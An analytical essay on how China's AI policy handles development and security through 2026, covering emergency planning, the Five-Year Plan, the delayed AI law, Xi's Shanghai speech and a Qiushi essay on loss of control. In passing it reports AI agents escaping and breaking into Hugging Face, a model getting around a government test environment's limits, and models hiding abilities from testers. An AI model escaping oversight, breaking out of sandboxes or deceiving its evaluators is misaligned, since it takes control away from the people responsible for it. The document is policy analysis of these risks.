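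Their remedy is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities, commits to testing for them and decides in advance what it will do at each threshold. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the developer might have to guard the model more closely or delay its release. The policy should always include some thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer has a plan before a model reaches them.

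The proposal fits the phases of Chinese emergency law fairly well. Thresholds and planned safeguards belong to prevention, and regular tests, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the seismic monitoring behind earthquake warnings, belong to monitoring. For the later phases, they suggest that developers be able to suspend use of a dangerous model both inside and outside the company, and that companies that rent out computing power look for rogue copies and cut off their access to hardware.

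In the grid example, this last measure might be the most valuable, since the owners of the servers are best placed to notice an unexplained copy. But they would have to examine what their customers run, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets.

The paper recommends following an incident with reviews that look for failures without punishing anyone, and then with regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Current practice is quite different, because under the national plan, investigation findings are grounds for holding people responsible. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs may say less about what went wrong, though investigators especially need their accounts when the technology is new.

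As a first step, Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators approve a generative AI service only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. Systems that the public can't use are exempt from filing, so a model that escaped from a laboratory during testing might never have gone through these checks. They also propose a duty in a future AI law, which could cover such models.

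AI developers have a poor record of keeping voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none has done so, according to the paper. Several foreign signatories have also failed to publish theirs, and in February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Zhang and colleagues cite this record as a reason to make such policies compulsory.

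They acknowledge that tests find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and that a company that checks itself may report too little. They also set a low threshold for a catastrophe, starting at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is about the level of the top grade for natural disasters. This makes AI easier to fit into existing plans, but it also means that "catastrophic" in Chinese emergency planning could refer to an event the size of a bad earthquake, far short of permanent loss of control or extinction.

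### What China had built and rehearsed by late 2026

The first practical test came in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that had spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators moved swiftly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told users to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they misbehaved.

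The authorities had acted on a warning before any major disaster, as an emergency system should allow. But this was an easy case, because the state could give orders to its own agencies and companies, the stated reason was data security, and nobody had to stop developing anything.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents in general. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters judged that the authorities considered the risk of AI escaping human oversight serious enough to plan for, and cited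 the loss-of-control principle in TC260's framework as part of its evidence.

By then, AI incidents had already occurred. In July, escaped OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July intrusion because more restricted American models proved less useful. Open models can therefore help emergency investigators, though they also bring risks.

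Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article on 13 September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Defences against a foreign attack would also help against a runaway Chinese agent, because in both cases operators must detect intruders and isolate systems. They would do less to make Chinese developers test their own models. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which may explain why they have mostly extended existing systems to cover it.

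The industry ministry has a more specialised emergency plan for data security incidents, with its own four grades and a leading group to direct the response. Work on procedures for AI was still going on in August 2026, when the ministry and other contributors submitted a revised draft guideline to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026) is about managing security incidents in generative AI services.

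The national plan requires the bodies in charge of emergency plans to hold regular drills, and officials who fail to do so can be disciplined. JETRO advises companies to rehearse their response to cyber incidents at least once a year and keep records for inspectors. The Reuters report describes rules, speeches and warnings, but no drill or dedicated response body for an escaped AI. The authorities may well hold such drills in secret, since a publicized exercise involving the power grid would reveal its weak points.

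An ordinary cyber drill can end when the power comes back, so it would cover only part of the problem. A harder exercise would start after power is restored, with copies of the AI agent still running in commercial data centres, and would make commanders decide how many unaffected businesses to take offline to find the copies.

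## AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan: what the development side asks for

The Chinese government wants nearly everyone to use AI agents, the same products that its emergency planners are learning to stop. Its adoption targets come from AI Plus, an initiative that the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, makes the initiative part of China's programme for 2026 to 2030. AI Plus and the plan set out most of the development goals that AI safety has to be coordinated with.

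### The AI Plus targets

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, such as AI-powered phones, connected cars and household robots. By 2030, adoption should pass 90 percent and AI should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

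The State Council's targets are percentages of an unspecified total, which could be people, companies or devices, so it is hard to tell how far China is from either one. Under a loose definition, every phone with a voice assistant might count. Ministries can still use the percentages and dates to report progress.

Much of the initiative is ordinary modernisation, such as better crop breeding, factory design and medical diagnosis. The parts about security mostly treat AI as a tool. The State Council wants AI to help with workplace inspections, disaster warnings, public security, policing online information and "maintaining and shaping national security". The initiative also promotes AI companions and the use of AI to provide emotional comfort. Less than a month later, TC260's framework listed emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk.

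The safety passage is the last of eight items on supporting the initiative, after models, data, computing power, applications, open-source software, talent and regulation. The problems it names are hallucinations, algorithmic bias and "black-box" models, whose workings people can't inspect. The State Council wants officials to assess risks in advance and to set up the monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi had requested that April. It also wants regulation to be "inclusive and prudent" and graded by risk. The passage gives no figures or deadlines and doesn't assign the work to an agency.

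Of the three problems, black-box models are the most closely related to loss of control, because people who can't see how a model reaches its decisions may not notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. The State Council doesn't make this connection. Its stated aim is for AI applications to be compliant, transparent and trustworthy, which is general enough to suit a bank's loan software as well.

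The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, coordinates the initiative. This could help safety, since the commission sees projects early, when they are easier to change. But its main job is to promote growth, and the State Council also asks for more tolerance of trial and error in AI applications. Such tolerance is sensible for a tool that schedules hospital appointments but riskier for an agent with access to a power grid.

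### The principle and the numbers in the 15th Plan

The coordination principle is the last of six core principles in the Plan, after Party leadership, putting people first, high-quality development, reform, and the balance between market and government. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, translates it as "Ensuring both development and security" in its English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Plan calls for China to strengthen security while it develops, to develop in a secure environment, and to prepare for worst cases. The same chapter keeps economic development as "our central task".

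The Plan's 20 main indicators are better evidence of priority than the order of its principles. Eight are binding, and the other twelve, including economic growth, are "anticipatory", meaning they are expectations. Both security indicators are binding. China must be able to produce about 725 million tonnes of grain a year, and energy equal to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal.

Chinese planners can therefore make a security requirement firmer than a growth target. They have done so for food and energy, but none of the 20 indicators measures AI safety or AI adoption. The indicator that comes closest to measuring adoption is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which has only an anticipatory target of rising from 10.5 to 12.5 percent by 2030.

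### General AI and the risks the Plan names

The Plan also calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". AI Safety in China identifies this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking, or AI with many uses. In DigiChina's forum on the Plan, the writer Johanna Costigan prefers the second reading and takes "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal, since the government's 2026 work report omits the term.

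On either reading, the Plan attaches no safety condition to the exploration. In the same chapter, it calls for studies of ultra-large computing clusters and for a system to evaluate what models can do. Such evaluations could reveal dangerous abilities, but the Plan presents them as part of improving models. A separate list of research priorities includes interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, alongside high-performance chips. Interpretability research is one of the more useful things a government can fund if it worries about deceptive AI.

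Most of the material on risk is in a later chapter about a "healthy and well-organized" digital economy. The Plan calls for a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for stronger versions of the algorithm filing and security assessments that China already has. The word "lifecycle" could matter a great deal. The chatbot rules apply once a service reaches the public, while a system that covered a model's whole life would also have to cover its training and its use inside the laboratory. The Plan doesn't specify whether the new system will cover those earlier stages.

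AI Safety in China reviewed every mention of AI in the Plan and found only three concrete risks: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They appear in one sentence, straight after a passage on platform companies, and the drafters promise to crack down on all three. These are things that people do with AI, and the police can punish them for it. The Plan doesn't name loss of control, although TC260 had made preventing it a governing principle six months earlier.

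AI Safety in China considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is a fair defence, since a list of AI dangers written in March 2026 may look out of date by 2030. But the drafters set a specific target for another technology, 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G, and that may date just as quickly.

People at the same political meetings did raise the larger danger. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" capabilities and permissions. His company has a commercial interest in such warnings. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for a mechanism to manage AI emergencies, with regular drills. The current minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that AI must remain under people's control.

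### Jobs as a separate concern

The Plan devotes more attention to employment than to any of the three named abuses. The drafters want a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on jobs, along with retraining and help for companies to keep their staff. Elsewhere they count on AI to create jobs. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, also spoke in July 2026 of the need to respond to AI's impact on employment and income distribution.

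The Plan also expects urban unemployment to stay below 5.5 percent. This figure is anticipatory and covers unemployment from every cause, but officials will notice if AI pushes unemployment up. They have no comparable figure for models that deceive their testers. The concern about jobs fits the older doctrine well, because mass unemployment could threaten social stability and, through it, the Party's standing.

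It also sets a limit on development that officials might enforce. A local government that sees factories dismiss thousands of workers has a reason to slow AI adoption there, but much less reason to slow a laboratory whose new model provides no jobs and has not yet harmed anyone.

### What changed since the 14th Plan

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, up from six in the 14th. AI Safety in China counts 30 in the 15th, presumably by a different method. The 14th Plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the 15th treats it as a way to raise productivity across the economy, often in the same words as AI Plus.

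The 15th Five-Year Plan covers AI safety more extensively than the 14th. The 14th Plan referred briefly to faster innovation in AI safety technology, while the 15th covers risk management, filing, assessment and ethics in several places. The development side has also expanded and now includes named industries, construction projects and purchasing policies, while the safety side consists mostly of systems that officials should improve.

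The 15th Plan also puts more emphasis than the 14th on security in a different sense, that of avoiding bottlenecks and controlling critical technology. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out that officials drafted the 14th Plan before the United States imposed its sweeping controls on chip exports, and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. They treated chips largely as a matter of modernisation. The drafters of the new Plan want China to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

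### Underdevelopment as a security risk

This change rests on an argument that Chinese officials often shorten to a slogan, such as the white paper's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that banks, hospitals, power stations and the armed forces increasingly depend on advanced chips and software. If these come from abroad, a foreign government can cut off the supply or use it to spy. China can end this dependence only by building its own chips and software, which will improve faster if many customers use them. On this reasoning, spreading AI rapidly is a security measure as well as an economic one.

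The argument has already shaped policy. The Plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and other key technologies. It also promotes "secure and reliable" information products. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts explains in the forum that the phrase is meant to reduce dependence on foreign products, so "secure" (*anquan*) here partly means Chinese. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, notes that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids. Some data centres with Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half.

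The case is strong where the danger is a hostile supplier. American export controls are already in force, and a hospital network that a foreign company can switch off is insecure however well its software behaves. Domestic ability also helps with defence. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the planning commission's department for innovation, claimed a Chinese model had helped handle a sudden international security incident. Wang probably meant the July break-in at Hugging Face. Safety research also needs computing power, and a country without capable models of its own would find it hard to study how such models misbehave.

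The argument fails when the AI system itself is the danger. A deceptive model runs just as well on a Chinese chip as on an American one. Faster adoption may increase the danger, because more agents will hold passwords and permissions in more places. The Plan specifically encourages the use of AI to regulate power systems, so having an agent in the grid is a policy goal as well as a scenario for emergency planners.

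There is also no obvious point at which a country has developed enough. If falling behind makes a country less secure, every American advance gives China a reason to speed up, and American officials can reason the same way about China. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the Plan and the American AI Action Plan, since both frame AI as crucial to strategic competition and support open models despite the safety risks. By following this reasoning, both governments could increase their exposure to an AI accident while believing they were becoming more secure.

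Even where the argument works, it supports building chips and software at home but not releasing models without testing them. However much China subsidises its chip industry, it could still require developers to check whether a model can help make a pathogen or resist being shut down. Such checks would put a cautious developer somewhat behind a careless rival, and neither AI Plus nor the Plan specifies how much of that disadvantage to accept.

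### The AI law that keeps moving

A national AI law could settle, at least on paper, how China coordinates development and security. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The AI Plus document repeated that phrase in August 2025. Members of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, kept proposing an AI law, but Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful update on the idea in that year's committee reports.

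Lawmakers instead added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the revised law took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and then to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It therefore contains both halves of the coordination principle, with development first. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the clause a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. It may become one, but it places duties on the state, not on developers.

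The law returned to the agenda in 2026, though the State Council and the legislature gave it different priority. In March the legislature's leadership promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). On 11 May the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive AI law in its annual plan. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, listed AI among its preparatory projects, which it will review if circumstances allow. The legislature scheduled 34 other bills for review that year, according to gmt8press (2026). An official English summary of both plans, China Daily's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), mentions teachers, road traffic and childcare but not AI.

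After that the planning commission became the law's most visible supporter. At the July briefing, Jiang Yi promised to speed up the law and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng said the commission would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It would also establish safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no date for the law and notes that China still has no national law specifically on AI.

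### The case for waiting

Zhi defends the delay. China began with narrow rules on particular problems, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. Zhi thinks these suit the different uses of AI better than a general law, which might contain little more than empty principles. In Zhi's view, lawmakers should write the comprehensive law once they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. Zhi also wants the law to give prominence to encouraging innovation, the point made in the headline of the Legal Daily interview.

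The Plan similarly calls for regulators in emerging industries to explore "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that this means letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly once concrete risks emerge. She argues that this permissive approach helped China's internet economy to grow and that officials have taken a similar stance on generative AI. However, she adds that sudden policy changes can frighten investors.

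For most products this is a reasonable way to regulate, and it spares companies from rules based on bad guesses. But it is hard to reconcile with the study guide's warning against developing first and governing later, and regulation may come only after the catastrophe it should have prevented. Rules for particular sectors also don't cover a model still in its developer's laboratory, because it belongs to no sector. Zhi's first condition may be hard to meet, since AI keeps changing while lawmakers study it.

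### Which goal waits

Development and security have very different timetables under the principle. The table includes a start-up plan from the industry ministry, which Legal Daily reported in September 2026, and the oversight system that the Third Plenum called for in 2024.

| Goal | Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of smart devices and AI agents | More than 70 percent | 2027 |
| New small technology companies in AI | More than 10,000 | 2028 |
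| Oversight system for AI safety | None | October 2029 |
| Adoption of smart devices and AI agents | More than 90 percent | 2030 |
| Core digital industries' share of the economy | 12.5 percent | 2030 |
| Lifecycle management of AI risk | None | None of its own |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not applicable | None |

Some safety work has gone ahead alongside development. Regulators had binding rules on chatbot content within a year of ChatGPT's release, and *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reports an official count of standards that cover much more than content. In June 2026 the State Council told officials to scale up the commercial use of AI and to hold the "bottom line" of safety, according to Xinhua. But China has not yet imposed a legal duty on developers to find out whether a model is dangerous and to stop if it is.

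The AI law would serve growth as well as safety, so delaying it hurts developers too. Companies want clearer rules on training data, intellectual property and liability, and Zhi considers the shortage of rules on data the most serious obstacle to the industry.

But developers can get what they need without a comprehensive law, because officials can supply data, computing power and money one measure at a time. Xinhua reported that on 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published 12 draft measures to make more data available for training and running AI, with public comment to follow. The measures include a mechanism for controlling risks from the output of AI companies' systems, but their main purpose is to support the industry. Officials could also require tests for dangerous capabilities through a short regulation from the CAC, but had not done so by early December.

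## Human survival in official words: Xi's July 2026 speech and the Qiushi essay

China was still preparing its AI law in the second half of 2026, but its leaders and Party writers had begun to describe the dangers of AI in stronger terms. In July Xi told an international audience that AI must always stay under human control. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), in which the pseudonymous Qing Yuan warns that AI might threaten human survival.

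### Xi's four points in Shanghai

Xi spoke on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that he had not addressed before. The audience included the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, according to ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asks how people should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He then makes four points.

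Xi begins with openness. He calls AI a new engine of world economic growth and wants countries to encourage open-source models and spread AI through industry. Second, he asks for AI that is "secure and controllable". Third, he asks for respect for different civilizations, whose diversity AI should not erode. Finally, he calls for a global governance framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries.

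On security, Xi repeats his 2025 request to the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He adds that governments should prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the official translation, he warns of "inherent and secondary risks", which sounds vague. The Chinese terms, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, are the ones TC260 uses for inherent and derivative risks in its framework, where full escape from human control is a derivative risk. Chinese officials who know the framework could therefore hear a more specific warning than foreign listeners did.

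Xi himself does not mention extinction, catastrophe or any particular dangerous ability, and he does not specify which humans should be in control. An engineer might take the phrase to mean that a model's operators can correct it and shut it down, while a security official might think first of the state's authority over companies and their models. A model that obeyed the Party perfectly would satisfy both, but it could still do great harm if its instructions were bad.

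Analysts disagreed about how seriously to take the speech. Reuters treated the line on human control as a sign that worries about losing control had reached China's highest-level political messaging. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written the day after the speech, went further and said that Xi had raised technical AI safety "to the highest policy agenda". Jordan Schneider, one of its writers, thought the speech might be a performance for foreigners, like Xi's 2017 address to the World Economic Forum, after which China put economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia.

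Chinese regulators' behaviour that month supports some of this doubt. The developer Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, and ChinaTalk saw no sign that officials had examined it closely before its release. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would show that officials took the models' power seriously, but would do more to preserve a Chinese advantage than to keep the models under control inside China.

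### The complaint about "overstretching" national security

Right after the line on human control, Xi calls on countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" when they deal with AI, and objects to any country putting its own security ahead of everyone else's. This sentence makes up about a quarter of the words in his point on security.

The Associated Press called it a longstanding Chinese complaint and linked it to American-led restrictions on China's access to some advanced technology. Xi does not name the United States. Qing Yuan is a little more direct and accuses "certain countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a tool, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations.

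The charge sounds odd from a government that counts 20 fields of national security, including food, the deep sea and AI itself. Chinese officials also apply the concept broadly to AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six principal risks from AI in an essay of 13 September 2026, including a threat to the political regime. According to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026), Chen warned that hostile use of AI could also endanger institutional and ideological security.

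Neither Xi nor Qing Yuan addresses the inconsistency directly, but their wording suggests how a Chinese official would answer. They object to security at other countries' expense. The holistic doctrine also includes promoting international security, so the official could argue that it covers many fields without aiming to make other countries less secure. Qing Yuan adds that sovereign states may choose the AI governance that suits their conditions. On this view, China's rules for its own chatbots are a domestic matter, while an American ban on chip exports reaches into another country's economy.

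This distinction has some merit. A Chinese rule about what a chatbot may tell Chinese users doesn't affect a hospital in Kenya, whereas a ban on selling the hospital chips might harm it considerably. But many security measures have effects on both sides of a border. China's preference for "secure" domestic products takes business from foreign suppliers, and the limits on access to Chinese models that regulators were considering would in effect be an export restriction. American officials can also argue that their chip controls protect the United States, because the chips could improve weapons aimed at it.

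Xi offers no test for telling a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one. Suppose a government refuses to export a model because evaluators found it could help an amateur design a pathogen. Under the first half of Xi's point, the government is preventing misuse. A country that wanted the model could use the second half to accuse the government of overstretching national security.

Chinese officials have already responded to some safety warnings in this way. Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings of autumn 2026 as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since the calls came from the country that was also restricting China's access to chips. Even a sincere proposal to slow down would therefore have to overcome fears that it was a trade weapon.

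### Taking the doctrine abroad

Xi's speech was the latest step in China's effort to promote its approach to AI internationally, which began with the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In it, China asked countries to put equal emphasis on development and security and to keep AI under human control, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The main ideas in Xi's 2026 point on security had therefore already appeared almost three years earlier.

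On 16 July 2026, the day before the speech, 29 countries including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan signed an agreement with China to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. State media, cited by ABC News, described it as an intergovernmental body for promoting global AI governance. Xi presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South and as a milestone in the history of AI.

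Xi's promises for the next five years are almost entirely about development. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These offers are useful, and MAZU could save lives. Xi made no comparable promise to test frontier models or share the results.

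WAICO could take up that work later. It would at least give its members, many of whom will use Chinese models, a place to discuss it. But an agreement on the most dangerous systems would also need the United States, whose companies build many of those systems, and Xi's complaint about overstretching is aimed mainly at Washington.

### Qing Yuan's list of dangers

Qing Yuan's essay, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, describes four kinds of difficulty countries face in governing AI together: AI keeps changing, its risks cross borders, rich countries control most of the technology, and countries disagree about ethics.

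Qing Yuan lists the threat to human survival last under the heading on cross-border risks, after more familiar problems. The list starts with deepfakes and biased algorithms that manipulate what people believe. The essay reports that in 2026 people in several countries used open-source tools to mass-produce and circulate fake recordings of politicians and altered historical footage. Attacks on infrastructure come next. Criminals used AI that year to break into water and power systems in a number of cities, and investigators had to trace the attacks through several countries.

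Armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons quickly, and AI in command systems leaves officers less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could rapidly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan points out that international law does not make clear who is responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon results in a war crime.

Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming" that frontier models have already shown signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks that threaten human survival might even appear. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI improving itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities.

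Qing Yuan's warning presents the signs of escape as already visible, but the different goals and the threat to survival as possibilities. The essay gives 2026 examples of deepfakes and infrastructure attacks but none of models escaping constraints, although TC260 had described several two months earlier.

Qing Yuan's term for the intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa*, is also less exact than the English. The more usual translation is *zhineng baozha*. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst". A burst could simply be a period of rapid progress, which weakens the link to the English-language theory. But this changes the warning little, because Qing Yuan spells out both the unexpected goals and the threat to survival.

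Qing Yuan gives catastrophe much more prominence than TC260 did in 2024, when the committee mentioned loss of control last in a list of ethical problems. Qing Yuan also puts catastrophe last, but because it is the worst. It still gets only one sentence in a long essay, whereas the gap between rich and poor countries has its own heading and World Bank figures. Qing Yuan notes that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

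### Do the remedies fit the dangers?

The last third of the essay is about solutions. They are spread over several paragraphs and Qing Yuan doesn't match them to particular dangers, but most can be paired up:

| Danger | What Qing Yuan proposes | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and manipulation | Better detection tools, shared as open source | Close |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Tools for tracing software flaws, and AI in monitoring and emergency response | Close |
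| Military escalation | Long-term talks on limiting autonomous weapons | Partial, with no proposed rule or date |
| Models that escape constraints and threaten survival | Research on trustworthy AI, red lines, and AI that always stays under human control | Mostly a statement of the goal |

In the last row, Qing Yuan copies Xi's July sentences on risk, monitoring and human control almost word for word, followed by the complaint about overstretching national security. The essay therefore goes well beyond the speech in describing the danger, but its main remedy is the same.

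Qing Yuan adds that countries should draw safety red lines that nobody may cross. This is the right kind of measure for a danger to human survival, because a red line can require a developer to stop before anything has gone wrong. But the essay doesn't specify where the lines should be, who should draw them or how anyone would check compliance. China already has a more exact model it could borrow, the voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI laboratory and Concordia AI.

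In the same sentence, Qing Yuan asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, and for countries to keep to the "bottom-line consensus" of coordinating development and security. This use of the phrase is unusual because a bottom line (*dixian*) in Chinese official language is normally a limit, like the one on farmland, whereas coordinating two goals is a method for making decisions. If every government adopted it, they would share a vocabulary but could still disagree about each model.

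Qing Yuan's first remedy is to use AI throughout governance, from monitoring and safety tests to risk assessment and emergency response, because technology changes faster than rules. This makes sense for finding deepfakes or software flaws, where there is too much material for people to check. It is riskier when the AI is checking a capable model that hides its abilities, because the checker may share the model's faults or miss them. People would also need a way to test the checker.

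The proposal for international cooperation is the hardest to reconcile with the danger. Qing Yuan wants countries to start with less politically sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, and to build trust through visible results before they take up harder ones.

This is quite reasonable as diplomacy. The essay admits that rival blocs won't reach a full consensus soon. Officials who have worked together on flood warnings may find it easier to call each other during an AI emergency, and demanding an agreement on frontier models first could leave countries with no cooperation.

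Qing Yuan complains that negotiations over one technical standard often take years, and that governments tend to respond to risks after they have spread. The essay describes advanced agents as already showing signs of continual self-evolution. If that is right, a sequence that starts with the weather may reach frontier models too late. Governments could work on both at once, but the list of subjects for long-term talks covers autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection, and leaves out the control of frontier models. Joint risk assessment, which comes closer, appears only among the kinds of cooperation that geopolitical rivalry has blocked.

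### How much authority a pen name carries

*Qiushi* essays have no binding force, and the pen name makes the political weight of this one harder to judge. Party newspapers and journals often use pen names for articles written by a group, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Qing Yuan is a scholar, an editor or a team in a Party office. When Chen Yixin wrote for *Qiushi* in 2024, readers knew that a minister was responsible for the essay.

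The journal's editors presumably approved of the sentence on human survival and thought it compatible with Xi's speech, which the essay calls the fundamental guide on the subject. They had a chance to reconsider on 27 November, eleven days after the essay appeared, when *Qiushi*'s website reissued the parts about dangers and remedies as two separate articles. The sentence appeared unchanged in the first article, so anyone who read only that one would have seen the warning without any of the proposed solutions.

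In June, *Qiushi*'s website had carried a quite different message in an article by Yang Jianlei from *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine from the same publisher. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production and denies that it is a mysterious "digital life". Yang considers both panic about machines replacing humans and blind faith in algorithms to be misunderstandings, and fears they could lead to strategic misjudgment.

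The two articles conflict less than they seem to. Yang argues that AI has no consciousness, moral responsibility or values of its own. Qing Yuan warns of a system that pursues goals its makers did not expect, which it could do without consciousness. Still, the articles differ greatly in emphasis, and Yang's more relaxed view appeared just five months earlier. The Party's theorists seem free to publish either view, so the November essay is better evidence that extinction has become an acceptable subject than that the Party has settled on an answer.

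### Strong language, or a new policy?

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist who had called the plenum's clause a big deal, considers Qing Yuan's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He seems right about both the language and the outlet. Earlier references to human survival came mostly from experts writing on the CAC's website and from TC260, a technical committee. *Qiushi* is written for officials in every field, most of whom will never read a framework on AI risk.

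jacquesthibs also records a more cautious reading, in which the essay expresses the journal's own view and marks no shift in policy, and notes that it contains no call to slow down. The remedies support this reading. They would not require any ministry to act differently, and the most concrete of them continue programmes that Xi had already announced in July. A real shift would probably show up elsewhere, for example in a rule that made developers test for the behaviour Qing Yuan describes.

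Chinese developers were discussing recursive self-improvement with much less alarm. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. If so, some of the people closest to the technology regard recursive self-improvement as ordinary engineering, while Qing Yuan thinks it could start a catastrophe.

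Academics had more room to speculate. In August, *Qunzhong*, a Party journal in Jiangsu province, invited scholars to answer the questions Xi had asked in Shanghai. Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, answered the one about thinking machines. Tang believes AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds, and asks whether people can keep their dominant position. He thinks AI lacks human intuition, morality and feeling for now, but leaves open whether it always will.

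Tang worries about AI for a different reason than Qing Yuan. Because AI learns from human civilization, Tang expects it to reflect that civilization's deceit, plunder and war, and thinks its relations with people will be "complex and dangerous" until people treat one another better. He would rather not set AI's path in advance, but that position gives regulators little guidance and is hard to reconcile with red lines that nobody may cross.

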